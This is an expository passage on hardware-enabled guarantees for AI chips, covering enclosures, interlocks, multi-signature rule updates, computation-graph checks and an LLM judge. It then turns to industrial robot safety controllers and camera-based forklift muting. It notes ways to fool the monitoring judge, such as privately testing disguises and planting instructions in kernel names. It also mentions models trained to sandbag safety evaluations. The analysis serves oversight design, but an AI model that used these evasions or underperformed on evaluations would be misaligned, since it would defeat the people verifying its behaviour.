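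Rival states might still suspect a hidden flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two blocs could each make a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor.

A secure enclosure protects the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for verification alone, because seals and cameras let inspectors see that someone has opened it, and the owner then faces the consequences. It isn't enough for enforcement, because an owner who no longer fears discovery could cut the enclosure open and disconnect the guarantee processor.

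A tamper-responsive enclosure would react before the owner could finish tampering. For example, its walls could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. Battery-powered sensors would detect the change, erase the secret keys and destroy the accelerator, perhaps by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

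Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall meant to keep tools out. Chips also fail, and opening the enclosure for repairs gives an attacker an opportunity. In April 2025, four devices on sale had the top rating under the FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought state attackers could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

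### The interlock

The interlock puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's only data path, so the guarantee processor can inspect and block whatever enters or leaves without relying on the accelerator's own reports. If it only received copies of the data, those copies could be falsified. The guarantee processor can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which lets it control which chips work together.

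Encryption takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne base their estimate for an H100's direct links to other GPUs, called NVLink, on about 75 operations per byte and a chip that can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations each second:

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034,

or roughly 3 percent. The cost depends on where the interlock sits:

| Data to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
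|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| Between GPUs, over NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| Between the GPU and the rest of the server, over PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |

An interlock farther from the chip is cheaper but can monitor less. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add one, because data center operators can already swap that card for another manufacturer's. A network card can monitor traffic between servers. To monitor activity within a server, it would have to read the accelerator's memory through other components, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

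### Rule changes that need several signatures

The rules are software, so authorized parties can change them after the chips are in use. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a device accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. A completely new set of rules might need a supermajority, while a change to one number within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. An update can also change who may sign later ones, so a coalition with enough signatures could remove the other parties for good unless a permanent part of the firmware prevents it.

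Owners might refuse to install a rule they dislike. To prevent this, the device could require an operating licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but create more work for operators.

Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline ruleset, a list of permitted uses that nobody can revoke. It might allow any work on small clusters or particular models that authorities have signed as safe. This would protect owners from a hostile or deadlocked group of approvers. However, the approvers couldn't reliably fix a loophole in the baseline or withdraw a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

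### Timetable and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started work in December 2026 would reach that point between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They thought that retrofitted parts or new firmware could be ready in two to four years if integration went smoothly.

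Nobody appears to have built a complete flexHEG device by late 2026, but some parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, and Kimpson used an H200 that the company Amodo Design had fitted with current sensors.

A more complete test is under way at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to add verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. One prototype is a control module that starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs power readings. Another is a programmable network card that monitors and restricts traffic. A separate computer compares their data with the operator's signed description of each job.

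The institute will not show Lucid its plan for attacking the system, and will publish the results even if the attacks succeed. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on algorithms but rated physical security and the security of the servers that recheck computations as not on track.

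### Four ways of checking a rule

Even a perfectly secure processor needs a method for determining whether a computation obeys a rule. Petrie and Aarne describe four.

The simplest approach is a manual audit of protected logs, including memory snapshots like Shavit's. The hardware shows that the records are genuine, and skilled engineers work out what they mean. This can take a long time, especially if each developer uses a different model design or has tried to disguise forbidden work. It also exposes the developer's secrets to the auditors.

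Automatic scanning keeps those secrets inside the device. The guarantee processor can measure some properties directly, such as the number of clock cycles or linked accelerators. To detect what it can't measure directly, such as whether a developer is using reinforcement learning, it would run a classifier on the program code, memory use and communication patterns. People set the classifier's categories when they label its examples, and it makes errors like those of the signal classifiers in the previous section.

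Petrie and Aarne suggest that a wrongly accused developer could prove its innocence without revealing its real work by building a small, harmless program that triggers the same false alarm. A violator who doesn't mind being caught trying can keep changing a forbidden program until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but a state could probably obtain it, and some agreements would require the parties to publish it.

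A computation graph is a more exact record. It lists each operation and the data it used, for example "multiply block A by block B, store the result as C, and send C to accelerator 12". The developer can declare the whole graph in advance or each operation as it happens. Declaring it in advance doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which blocks of weights the chip uses. Declaring operations as they happen also avoids the limits that Rice's theorem places on predicting a program's behavior, since the graph records what the program did.

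The guarantee processor then checks the declarations by redoing a random sample of the work. If it rechecks one operation in 192, and a developer has falsified 1,000 operations, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995.

If the developer has falsified only one operation, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

The record gets large quickly. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that each takes one kilobyte to describe, so each accelerator adds 10 kilobytes a second. For 100,000 accelerators, that is 1 gigabyte a second, or about 2.5 million gigabytes over a 29-day run. No single guarantee processor could store or analyze that much, so the processors would have to divide the work or keep short summaries, such as the running total of FLOPs described earlier.

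Ten kernels a second is probably too low. A 70-billion-weight model typically has about 80 layers, each of which needs several kernels, so generating a single token takes hundreds. But the same sequence repeats for every token, so a well-designed log could describe it once.

An accurate graph can show how many operations contributed to a model and whether the weights changed in response to errors. It can also reveal reinforcement learning, once someone has defined it as a pattern in the graph in which the model produces answers, another program scores them, and the weights change according to the scores. But the pattern can be the same whether the scores reward honest answers or persuasive lies, so someone has to examine the scoring program to tell which.

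The remaining method is to let developers use the accelerator only through a restricted programming framework. If developers must specify the number and size of a model's layers, checking a limit on model size takes one comparison. If the framework has no function for a certain kind of loop, developers can't write one. The designers define what a program's operations mean in advance, when they choose which functions to include.

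This avoids many false alarms, but researchers would have to wait for the designers to approve new methods. It also can't exclude harmful purposes, because a model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons both need matrix multiplication.

Petrie and Aarne recommend that the most ambitious research focus on computation graphs that developers declare as they go, combined with automatic checks. They estimate that basic checks, such as counting FLOPs, would take about four person-years to develop once the graphs were reliable, and more sophisticated checks would take at least ten.

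### A language model as the judge

Petrie and Aarne suggest running a large language model inside the secure hardware to catch cases that simple checks would miss. The model would check kernel logs and usage statistics for signs that a developer had disguised forbidden work. Because the model would run locally, developers could be confident that their secrets stayed on site. Petrie and colleagues similarly imagine an AI agent that examines detailed records on behalf of another country and reports only its main conclusion.

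Such a check could work as follows:

1. The guarantee processor compares the hash of the judge, including its instructions, with the hash that the approving parties signed.
2. It gives the judge the protected log and the text of the rule.
3. The judge returns a verdict of "compliant" or "violation".
4. The processor signs the verdict, and may halt the accelerator if the verdict is "violation".

The hardware can guarantee that the approved judge model processed the genuine log and that its verdict took effect. But the verdict may be wrong, because it is the output of a trained model, like that of the attested classifier in the chat service. A circuit can exactly enforce the rule "follow this model's verdict", and whether that amounts to the intended rule depends on the model's training.

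Extra processors don't correct the judge's mistakes. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which protects against one faulty or sabotaged chip. But if all three run the same judge on the same log, they will return the same wrong verdict. Rival blocs could each train their own judge, but two judges can return different verdicts even when both work as intended. A device that locked whenever its processors returned different verdicts could then stop legitimate work.

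The cost of reading the logs is another constraint. At about four bytes per token, 10 kilobytes a second is 2,500 tokens a second. A judge with 70 billion weights would need

2,500 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second,

almost as much as the 4 × 10¹⁴ that an H100 sustains in the earlier examples. Reading everything would therefore take nearly one extra H100 for every H100 under supervision. A judge with 7 billion weights would need a tenth as much, but would probably be easier to fool. A large judge could read only samples or summaries, and might then miss the relevant part.

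Developers would also have a strong incentive to fool the judge. If they can get a copy of it, they can test disguises in private until one works. The logs may also contain text the developer wrote, such as kernel names, which could include instructions meant to influence the verdict.

Petrie and Aarne's main defense is to improve the judge over time and have it reread old logs, so a developer who escapes detection today would still risk being caught next year. This should deter a company that expects to face regulators for many years, but it would do much less to deter a government that needs to train only one forbidden model and is willing to be caught afterward.

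### Safety evaluations and controlled deployment

Supporters also expect guarantee processors to prove claims about a model's safety. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Nora Ammann and Dalrymple for the Washington think tank IFP, says developers could prove that a model had passed a safety evaluation or had not been trained on data relevant to biological weapons.

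Attestation can already tie a test result to a particular model. A guarantee processor could go further by requiring a test at regular intervals during training and refusing to continue if the model's score on dangerous abilities exceeded a limit. The hardware would enforce the schedule and the limit, but the test's designers would decide what the score measured. If a developer had trained the model to perform badly on such tests, its score would stay low and training would continue. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They think the hardware could perhaps verify that no such training had happened, but that this would be hard to do without revealing the developer's secrets.

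The claim about biological weapons data is similar. The device can check that the hash of every training file is on an approved list, but people or a trained classifier have to decide which files belong on it.

Controlled deployment means a model can leave the device only in encrypted form, and only for approved devices that will run it with certain safeguards. This would help a developer that wants to distribute a powerful model widely, because a customer who never has the decrypted weights can't fine-tune away the model's refusals unless the device allows it. The hardware can enforce the encryption and the presence of the safeguards, but it can't make the safeguards more accurate.

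The device also can't track how an answer is used after it leaves. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, someone uses a model to search for security flaws in a computer system, and the device can't determine whether that person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule that a model may run only in civilian data centers has the same weakness, because the device can't identify who ultimately benefits from the work.

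Developers could also combine several models, each below a legal limit, into a larger system that passes short messages between them. Each device might be unable to distinguish another model's message from a user's question. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an authenticated connection to an individual person, or having regulators look for large numbers of similar training runs.

### The dispute over flexHEG

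IFP argues that governments must now choose between leaving AI unsupervised and intruding on its users, and that guarantee processors would remove much of this conflict. It compares the processors to odometers, which made people more willing to buy used cars because sellers could prove how far the cars had traveled. The comparison works well for a count of training computation, but a safety evaluation is more like a roadworthiness inspection, because the result depends on what the inspectors chose to check.

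Supporters also believe engineers can make the device secure enough. In *flexHEG*, Davidad pointed to HACMS, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. Its developers used formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Such a proof could make a guarantee processor much harder to hack, but it would not protect the chip from physical attack or show that the specification captured what the people who wrote the rule meant.

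Critics doubt that rival states could trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might alter individual transistors during manufacture or replace the chip inside its package, and no software update could undo either change.

This is why their own recording device, described earlier, does not rely on a processor that both sides must trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach. These systems are not ready either. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for demonstrations and research into whether manufacturers could produce the devices at scale. Using these systems also means giving up the ability to stop a forbidden computation as it happens.

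Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that people will still be able to circumvent both on-chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype that industry could then develop. That is cheap compared with a large data center, but the prototype would have to meet many requirements at once. Petrie and Aarne list 25, from resisting physical attack to barely slowing the connections between chips. The rules would also need continual revision as developers changed how they train models.

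A working system could also be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that global control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse", since whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over every owner. Requiring several rival states to approve each rule would make it harder for one government to use the rules for its own political aims, but would not protect people from a rule that all those governments wanted.

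The paper argues that a device configured only for verification gives states no coercive power they don't already have. That is true of the device itself, but a government could still require owners to submit the device's reports and punish those who refused. Cheap, reliable reports would make such a law easier to enforce.

The authors also accept that flexHEG might arrive too late, or be unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough to use simpler methods. They recommend keeping inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence work available, partly because governments could introduce many of them sooner. These methods can also supply context that a guarantee processor lacks. For example, an informant inside a company may know whether its staff are looking for security flaws to repair them or to break in.

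## Safety controllers in industrial robot cells

Factories were using independent controllers to enforce limits on machines long before anyone proposed guarantee processors for AI chips. An industrial robot usually works in a cell, an area surrounded by fences, gates and sensors. Its main controller plans the movements. A separate safety PLC (programmable logic controller) reads the sensors and can cut the robot's power whatever the main controller commands.

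Each protective action, such as stopping the robot when a gate opens, is a safety function. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes safety functions as the ability to prevent a hazard, or to detect one and bring the equipment to a safe state. For a robot, the safe state is usually a standstill with the motor power off. Designers have to check that this is safe in the particular cell, because a magnetic gripper drops its load when it loses power.

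### From a light beam to the motors

Suppose someone walks into the cell through an opening with a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts. The system responds in a fraction of a second:

1. The person's body blocks a beam, and the curtain switches off two separate signals. Both signals are on only while every beam is clear, so a cut cable has the same effect as a person.
2. The safety PLC reads the signals through two input channels and compares them. It orders a stop if either is off. If they still disagree after a short permitted delay, it also reports a fault and won't restart until someone has cleared it.
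3. Two processors in the PLC run the same safety program and compare their results. A watchdog, a timer that the program has to reset in every cycle, orders a stop if the program hangs or runs late.
4. The PLC cuts the current to two contactors, heavy-duty switches that sit one after the other in the robot's power supply. Springs pull them open. Either one can disconnect the motors, so the stop still works if the other has welded shut.
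5. A small extra contact on each contactor reports whether it has opened. If one is stuck, the PLC refuses to start the robot again.

The robot stays off after the person leaves the beam. DGUV's *Ein- und Auslauföffnungen für Paletten* (2012), advice from Germany's statutory accident insurers on pallet openings, calls for a reset button that nobody can reach from inside the hazard zone. After a reset, someone still has to start the machine at its control panel.

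A machine can be dangerous when it restarts after an outage. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the American engineers' society NSPE, describes a 2023 incident at an Australian coal mine in which autonomous trucks lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator climbed out of the cab during the outage. When the link returned, a truck started moving again and reversed into the excavator, but nobody was hurt.

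A safety PLC stores its rules at the machine and enforces them without a network, regardless of how the main controller chooses the robot's movements. NSPE therefore considers it sound for an AI system to optimize a process within limits that PLC interlocks enforce, but warns that AI systems increasingly make decisions those interlocks were never designed to cover.

### What a SIL 3 rating covers

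Engineers rate a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that a fault stops it from working when needed. According to the German industry association ZVEI, this rating is a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 62061 and a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1.

| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
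| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

Rockwell Automation's *Safety Function* describes an example design that uses a light curtain and a safety controller to reach PL e. At the upper limit for that level, 10⁻⁷ per hour, one such function would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years of continuous operation. A company with 1,000 of them could expect a dangerous failure about every 14 months. An injury would also require someone to enter the cell before anyone discovered the fault.

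Engineers calculate a light curtain's performance level because they can't test one for 1,140 years. Phoenix Contact, which makes control components, lists the inputs as the circuit's structure, the average time before each component fails dangerously, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and protection against causes that disable both channels together.

Shared causes can account for most of the risk that both channels of a safety controller fail together. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if 2 percent of failures come from something that disables both channels, such as water in the control cabinet, both fail together at a rate of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is too high for SIL 3.

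The rating measures how reliably the function acts as specified, but not whether the specification fits the hazard. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm that was supposed to sound if a firefighting water supply failed. The alarm worked by detecting low pressure. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. A more reliable pressure sensor would have given the same reading.

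Such errors were common in a British review of 34 control-system incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the main cause was an inadequate specification in 15 of them (44 percent). Changes made after the system entered service caused another 20 percent. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although the regulator, HSE, maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings were still valid.

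### How far away the curtain has to be

A light curtain protects someone only if the robot stops before the person reaches it. The current edition of ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), therefore requires a minimum separation distance between the sensor and the hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z.

K is the speed of approach, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. D (D_DS in the standard) is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. Earlier editions called this the intrusion distance. Z covers other allowances, such as for measurement error.

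For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s and a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds, K × T is 480 mm. The rest depends largely on the sensor's resolution. If a curtain reliably detects objects 55 mm thick, a forearm can pass between the beams but an upper arm can't. The standard's formula for this range gives

D = 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm,

so the curtain has to be at least 868 mm from the hazard, plus any allowance Z. If the resolution is 70 mm, a whole arm can pass undetected. D is then 850 mm and the minimum distance rises to 1,330 mm.

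DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) does the same calculation for a sensor that sits above a robot and monitors a cylinder of space around it. It adds 50 mm for errors in locating the person and another allowance equal to the sensor's resolution. The last column below shows the resulting floor area for a robot with a reach of 1.5 m.

| Sensor resolution | Reach before detection | Separation distance | Floor area |
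|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 19 m² |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm | 27 m² |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm | 30 m² |

These distances are too short if a person moves faster or the robot stops more slowly than assumed. In a virtual-reality test with 20 people, DGUV confirmed the figure of 1,600 mm/s for walking. But ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and someone running at 4 m/s travels 1,200 mm in 0.3 seconds. If worn brakes raise the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s travels another 160 mm before the robot stops.

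People can also go under a sensor's field. The 2010 edition allowed the field to start up to 300 mm above the floor. When DGUV tested this height with 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, 41 could crawl underneath. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 could, and at 200 mm only one could. A curtain with a perfect reliability rating could therefore have met the 2010 edition and still failed to detect a teenager crawling under it. The current limit for detecting a person's whole body is 200 mm, unless a risk assessment shows that 300 mm is enough.

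### Limits on speed, workspace and force

A safety controller can monitor the robot as well as the people around it. Sensors in the robot's joints measure the joint angles, and the controller uses these to calculate the position and speed of the tool. If the tool leaves its permitted space or moves too fast, the controller stops the robot.

A speed limit is useful because an object's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm and load weighing 50 kg together have 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s, but less than 2 joules at 250 mm/s, a common limit when an operator is inside the cell to program the robot.

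The ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots covers these limits, and its 2025 edition treats them in much more detail. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of the part on robots required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the old standard often required performance level (PL) d for everything. The new edition sets a level for each function, such as speed monitoring or an emergency stop, based on the risk. Very weak robots form a separate class with lower requirements, usually PL b, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. ANSI, the American standards body, reports that the standard includes a test for the maximum force these robots can exert.

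Robots that share a space with people can use power and force limiting. The controller estimates contact force from motor currents or torque sensors and stops the robot when the force gets too high. The permitted force depends on the part of the body. A 2016 specification that ISO has now largely absorbed into the standard allowed a steady 140 newtons against the chest and 65 against the face.

The sensor reading leaves out context, as do the physical limits Young proposes for AI agents. For example, a push is much more dangerous if the robot is holding a knife. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard on complete robot cells, similarly contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, workpiece and task, can be suitable for working alongside people. The people who assess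 the application have to decide whether it is suitable.

Another option is speed and separation monitoring, which lets the robot keep moving near a person as long as the distance between them is large enough to stop in time. A moving robot also covers some of that distance itself, so ISO 13855 has a version of its formula for moving hazards with an extra term, S_M:

S = (K × T) + D + S_M + Z.

Suppose a robot approaches at 1,000 mm/s, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes and stops in 0.2 seconds. The robot travels 100 mm before braking and another 100 mm while braking, so S_M is 200 mm. The person walks 480 mm in the same 0.3 seconds, for a total of 680 mm plus D and Z.

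At 250 mm/s, the same brakes stop the robot in only 0.05 seconds. The robot travels about 31 mm and the person 240 mm, for a total of 271 mm plus the same allowances. Slowing down therefore lets the person come about 400 mm closer before the robot must stop. The controller needs measurements of the person's distance and the robot's speed, but no information about what the person intends to do.

### Fences instead of recognition

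A light curtain reacts the same way to a visitor, a mechanic and a falling box, because it can't recognize a human being. A fence makes this acceptable, because nothing should enter the cell while the robot is running. Designers replace the rule "do not injure a person" with "remove power if anything crosses this line", which a simple sensor can enforce.

The replacement rule is stricter than the original in some situations and weaker in others. It stops the robot for a mechanic who would have been safe in the far corner, but does not protect someone who gets in without crossing the line. At a Scottish fish-processing plant in October 2024, a supervisor went to clear a blockage in a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. He found the interlocked safety gate difficult to open, so he removed a loose panel and went in that way, which the interlock could not detect because it sensed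 only whether the gate was open. The machine caught him, and he suffered multiple fractures and two collapsed lungs (HSE Network, 2026).

### Letting pallets through

Goods have to enter and leave most cells, and a light curtain that stopped the robot for every pallet would make the cell impractical. The usual solution is muting, which SICK's *Functional safety*, quoting ISO 13849, defines as a "temporary automatic suspension of a safety function". The controller has to suspend the curtain for a pallet but not for a person, and it can do this without recognizing either.

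Rockwell Automation's *Four Sensor Bi-Directional Muting (FSBM)* describes a ready-made function for its safety PLCs. Two sensors stand in front of the light curtain and two behind it. An arriving pallet has to block sensor 1, sensor 2, the curtain, sensor 3 and sensor 4 in that order, until it blocks all five at once, and then clear them in the same order. The controller mutes the curtain when the pallet reaches sensor 2, and any other sequence switches off the output that keeps the machine running.

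Five devices, each either blocked or clear, have 32 possible combinations. Only 10 occur as a pallet passes through correctly, and each of the other 22 has its own fault code.

Suppose the four sensors are at 0, 300, 700 and 1,000 mm along the conveyor, and the curtain is at 500 mm. A pallet 1,200 mm long can block all four sensors and the curtain at once. A person who measures 400 mm from front to back can block sensors 1 and 2 together, which starts muting. But after another 100 mm, the person no longer blocks sensor 1 and still hasn't reached the curtain. Blocking only sensor 2 is one of the 22 faults, so the machine stops.

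The system in effect measures length, which works because pallets are usually longer than people are deep. But someone who pushes a long enough trolley through the opening can produce the same sequence as a pallet. The function's timers set only a maximum time between one sensor and the next, so they detect a stalled pallet but not a person who moves faster than any pallet. Rockwell Automation therefore warns designers to arrange the sensors so that a person can't reproduce the sequence, and notes that the opening may need extra guards.

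### How muting misjudges

While the curtain is off, the pallet has to keep people out. DGUV calls this an assumption and points out that a person can get in over empty pallets and low loads. Cells that often handle such loads need a system that measures the height of each one and turns off the curtain only up to that height.

A narrow load leaves a gap at the side. According to IPESearch's *Improving machine safety* (2026), the relevant standard limits this gap to 200 mm, but real gaps are often much wider. The article draws on the sensor maker Leuze, which sells alternatives to muting, though the hazards it describes are easy to verify. For example, some factories handle mesh containers that the muting sensors can't detect reliably, so they use the pallet underneath as the trigger. The standard does not permit this, because anyone could switch off the curtain by putting an empty pallet in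 front of it.

Muting can also mislead people nearby, who may see a forklift drive through a muted curtain and think it has triggered the curtain and stopped the machine. Leuze suggests stopping the machine whenever a forklift enters and restarting it automatically when sensors in the floor detect the forklift leaving.

For pallets, one of Leuze's alternatives replaces the muting sensors with a signal from the plant's ordinary controller. The controller sends the signal when a pallet is less than 200 mm from the curtain, too close for a person to slip in ahead of it. The curtain then permits an interruption that begins within four seconds. This makes the curtain harder to bypass with a stray pallet, but whether it permits an interruption now depends partly on a controller outside the safety system.

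Muting can also fail harmlessly. If an overhanging load reaches sensor 2 and the curtain at the same moment, the machine stops with the pallet stuck in the opening. The Rockwell Automation function has an override that powers the machine, even if faults are present, while an operator who can see the opening holds down a control. It lasts at most 30 seconds if the programmer has set that limit. During the override, the operator has to make sure that nobody is in the way.

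### Stoppages and bypasses

Suppose people enter a cell 20 times in an eight-hour shift, and each entry stops the robot for two minutes, including the reset. The robot is then idle for 40 minutes, or about 8 percent of the shift. Slow sensors and controllers reduce output further. Gaganam (2026) says in *Closing the latency gap* that an ordinary PLC typically takes 10 to 50 milliseconds to run each cycle of its program. A robot arm moving at 2 m/s travels 20 to 100 mm in that time, so engineers make the safety zones larger or the robot slower. Gaganam's company develops a faster controller to adjust the robot's movements, but would still leave certified functions such as the emergency stop to the safety PLC.

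Fences also make it harder to change what a cell does. A new robot program takes minutes to load, but a larger workpiece may require a wider opening, a different light curtain position and a new risk assessment. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, calls fixed cages a bottleneck for robots that often switch tasks and proposes safety zones that software can redraw. Sharif is a founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, so the proposal is partly a sales argument, but the objection to fixed cages is reasonable for a factory that makes many different products.

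Inconvenient safeguards can become a safety problem because people look for ways around them. In the virtual-reality study, some participants kept well away from the robot's zone, while others entered it more often. DGUV observes that some operators accept zone violations that don't slow the work much. It recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard to reduce the incentive to bypass the safeguard.

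A machine's danger zone needs a sensor that stops the machine, even if signs warn workers to stay out. HSE's *Major builders merchant fined £2.2 million after worker killed in conveyor crush* (2026) describes a company that knew employees were entering a conveyor's danger zone and had put up signs asking them not to. Camera footage showed 19 entries between April 14 and May 23, 2024. In the fatal accident, the operator noticed that a pack of timber was not moving properly, reversed it and then ran it forward again, and the pack struck the worker a second time.

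### Who can change the safety program

The first safety circuits were fixed wiring, which an engineer could change only with tools. A safety PLC runs a program, so a factory can adapt it to new work, but someone can also make it less safe by changing a number. For example, setting the muting function's maximum muting time to zero disables that timer. If an engineer does this to end nuisance stops, the hardware and its reliability rating remain unchanged.

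Manufacturers restrict such changes with passwords, key switches and a signature of the approved program. Like the hashes in an attestation report, the signature shows whether the program has changed, but not whether the approved program was correct. Connected controllers also need protection from outsiders, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements.

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left a key switch in the programming position. Redundant processors in some of the controllers then detected a mismatch in their code and shut down the process, which led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

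## Robots whose safety function depends on trained perception

In a robot cell, a light curtain can stop the robot when anything crosses a line. A warehouse loading dock has no such line because people and forklifts share the floor, so a safety system has to distinguish workers from pallets if it is to avoid stopping for every pallet. Some new designs use a trained model to make that distinction.

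### A forklift in a trailer

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) reported the launch of NVIDIA's robot safety platform on June 22, 2026. One of its main examples is an autonomous forklift that loads truck trailers and has onboard safety sensors that slow or stop it near obstacles. NVIDIA explains that inside a trailer, these sensors can wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles in the forklift's path, so it crawls or stops.

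Muting the onboard sensors would solve this, as muting a light curtain lets a pallet into a robot cell, but only while nobody is nearby. NVIDIA therefore adds cameras around the dock, which create what it calls a "virtual fence". The system works in seven steps:

| Step | What carries it out | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Film the dock | Cameras | A blocked lens or lost signal |
| Find and track people and forklifts | A trained neural network | Missing a person |
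| Compare their positions with zones and lines on the floor | Ordinary software, using zones that people drew | A zone that is too small |
| Check the image quality | Software that has learned each camera's normal images | Accepting a clear image in which the network missed someone |
| Combine reports from several cameras | Ordinary software | Discarding a correct report because its confidence is low |
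| Decide whether to mute the onboard sensors | A fixed rule | Acting on a wrong count |
| Suspend or restore the onboard limits | The forklift's safety system | A faulty component |

According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the system mutes the sensors if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in a restricted zone near the entrance. If any of these conditions fails, it restores the onboard limits.

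This rule can run on a "safety island", a part of NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer with its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA designed it to support functions up to SIL 3, the highest level in the earlier table of machine safety ratings. The neural network runs elsewhere on the computer, so a crash there should not disable the island. Developers can also run the rule on the main processor, but they lose that isolation.

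The safety island makes the system very likely to apply the rule correctly, but it can't fix a wrong input. If the network misses a worker, the island will mute the sensors as the rule requires. A language model acting as judge inside a guarantee processor has the same weakness.

The design sensibly keeps the onboard limits on unless the cameras and software allow them to be lifted. After a serious fault, such as a lost connection, the decision program restores the limits and keeps them on until it receives a release request. It rejects the request if any fault remains.

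However, an all-clear from a neural network is weaker evidence that nobody is there than an all-clear from a light curtain. The curtain's all-clear signal stops when a person blocks the beam or a cable is cut. The network only signals when it detects someone, so its output is the same whether the dock is empty or the network has missed a person.

The count can also be wrong. Suppose two workers walk into the trailer side by side and the network counts them as one person. When one of them leaves, the count returns to zero. If the other is still deep inside the trailer, outside the restricted zone, the system can mute the sensors on the forklift while that worker is in front of it.

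When NVIDIA's software combines reports, it passes on an event only if its confidence is high enough, which prevents a shadow from stopping the forklift. But a high threshold is less safe for reports that someone has entered the area, because the system may ignore a worker whom one camera has seen only partly.

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the trailer design as a "safety concept" that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected. This inspection is an earlier step than certifying a finished system at a particular dock. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* call the software an early-access release and warn against using its unfinished features in production. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* states that the example has been validated for only one forklift. If a second forklift enters the area, the software may not reliably match its commands to the right vehicle.

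### Steam, darkness and blocked lenses

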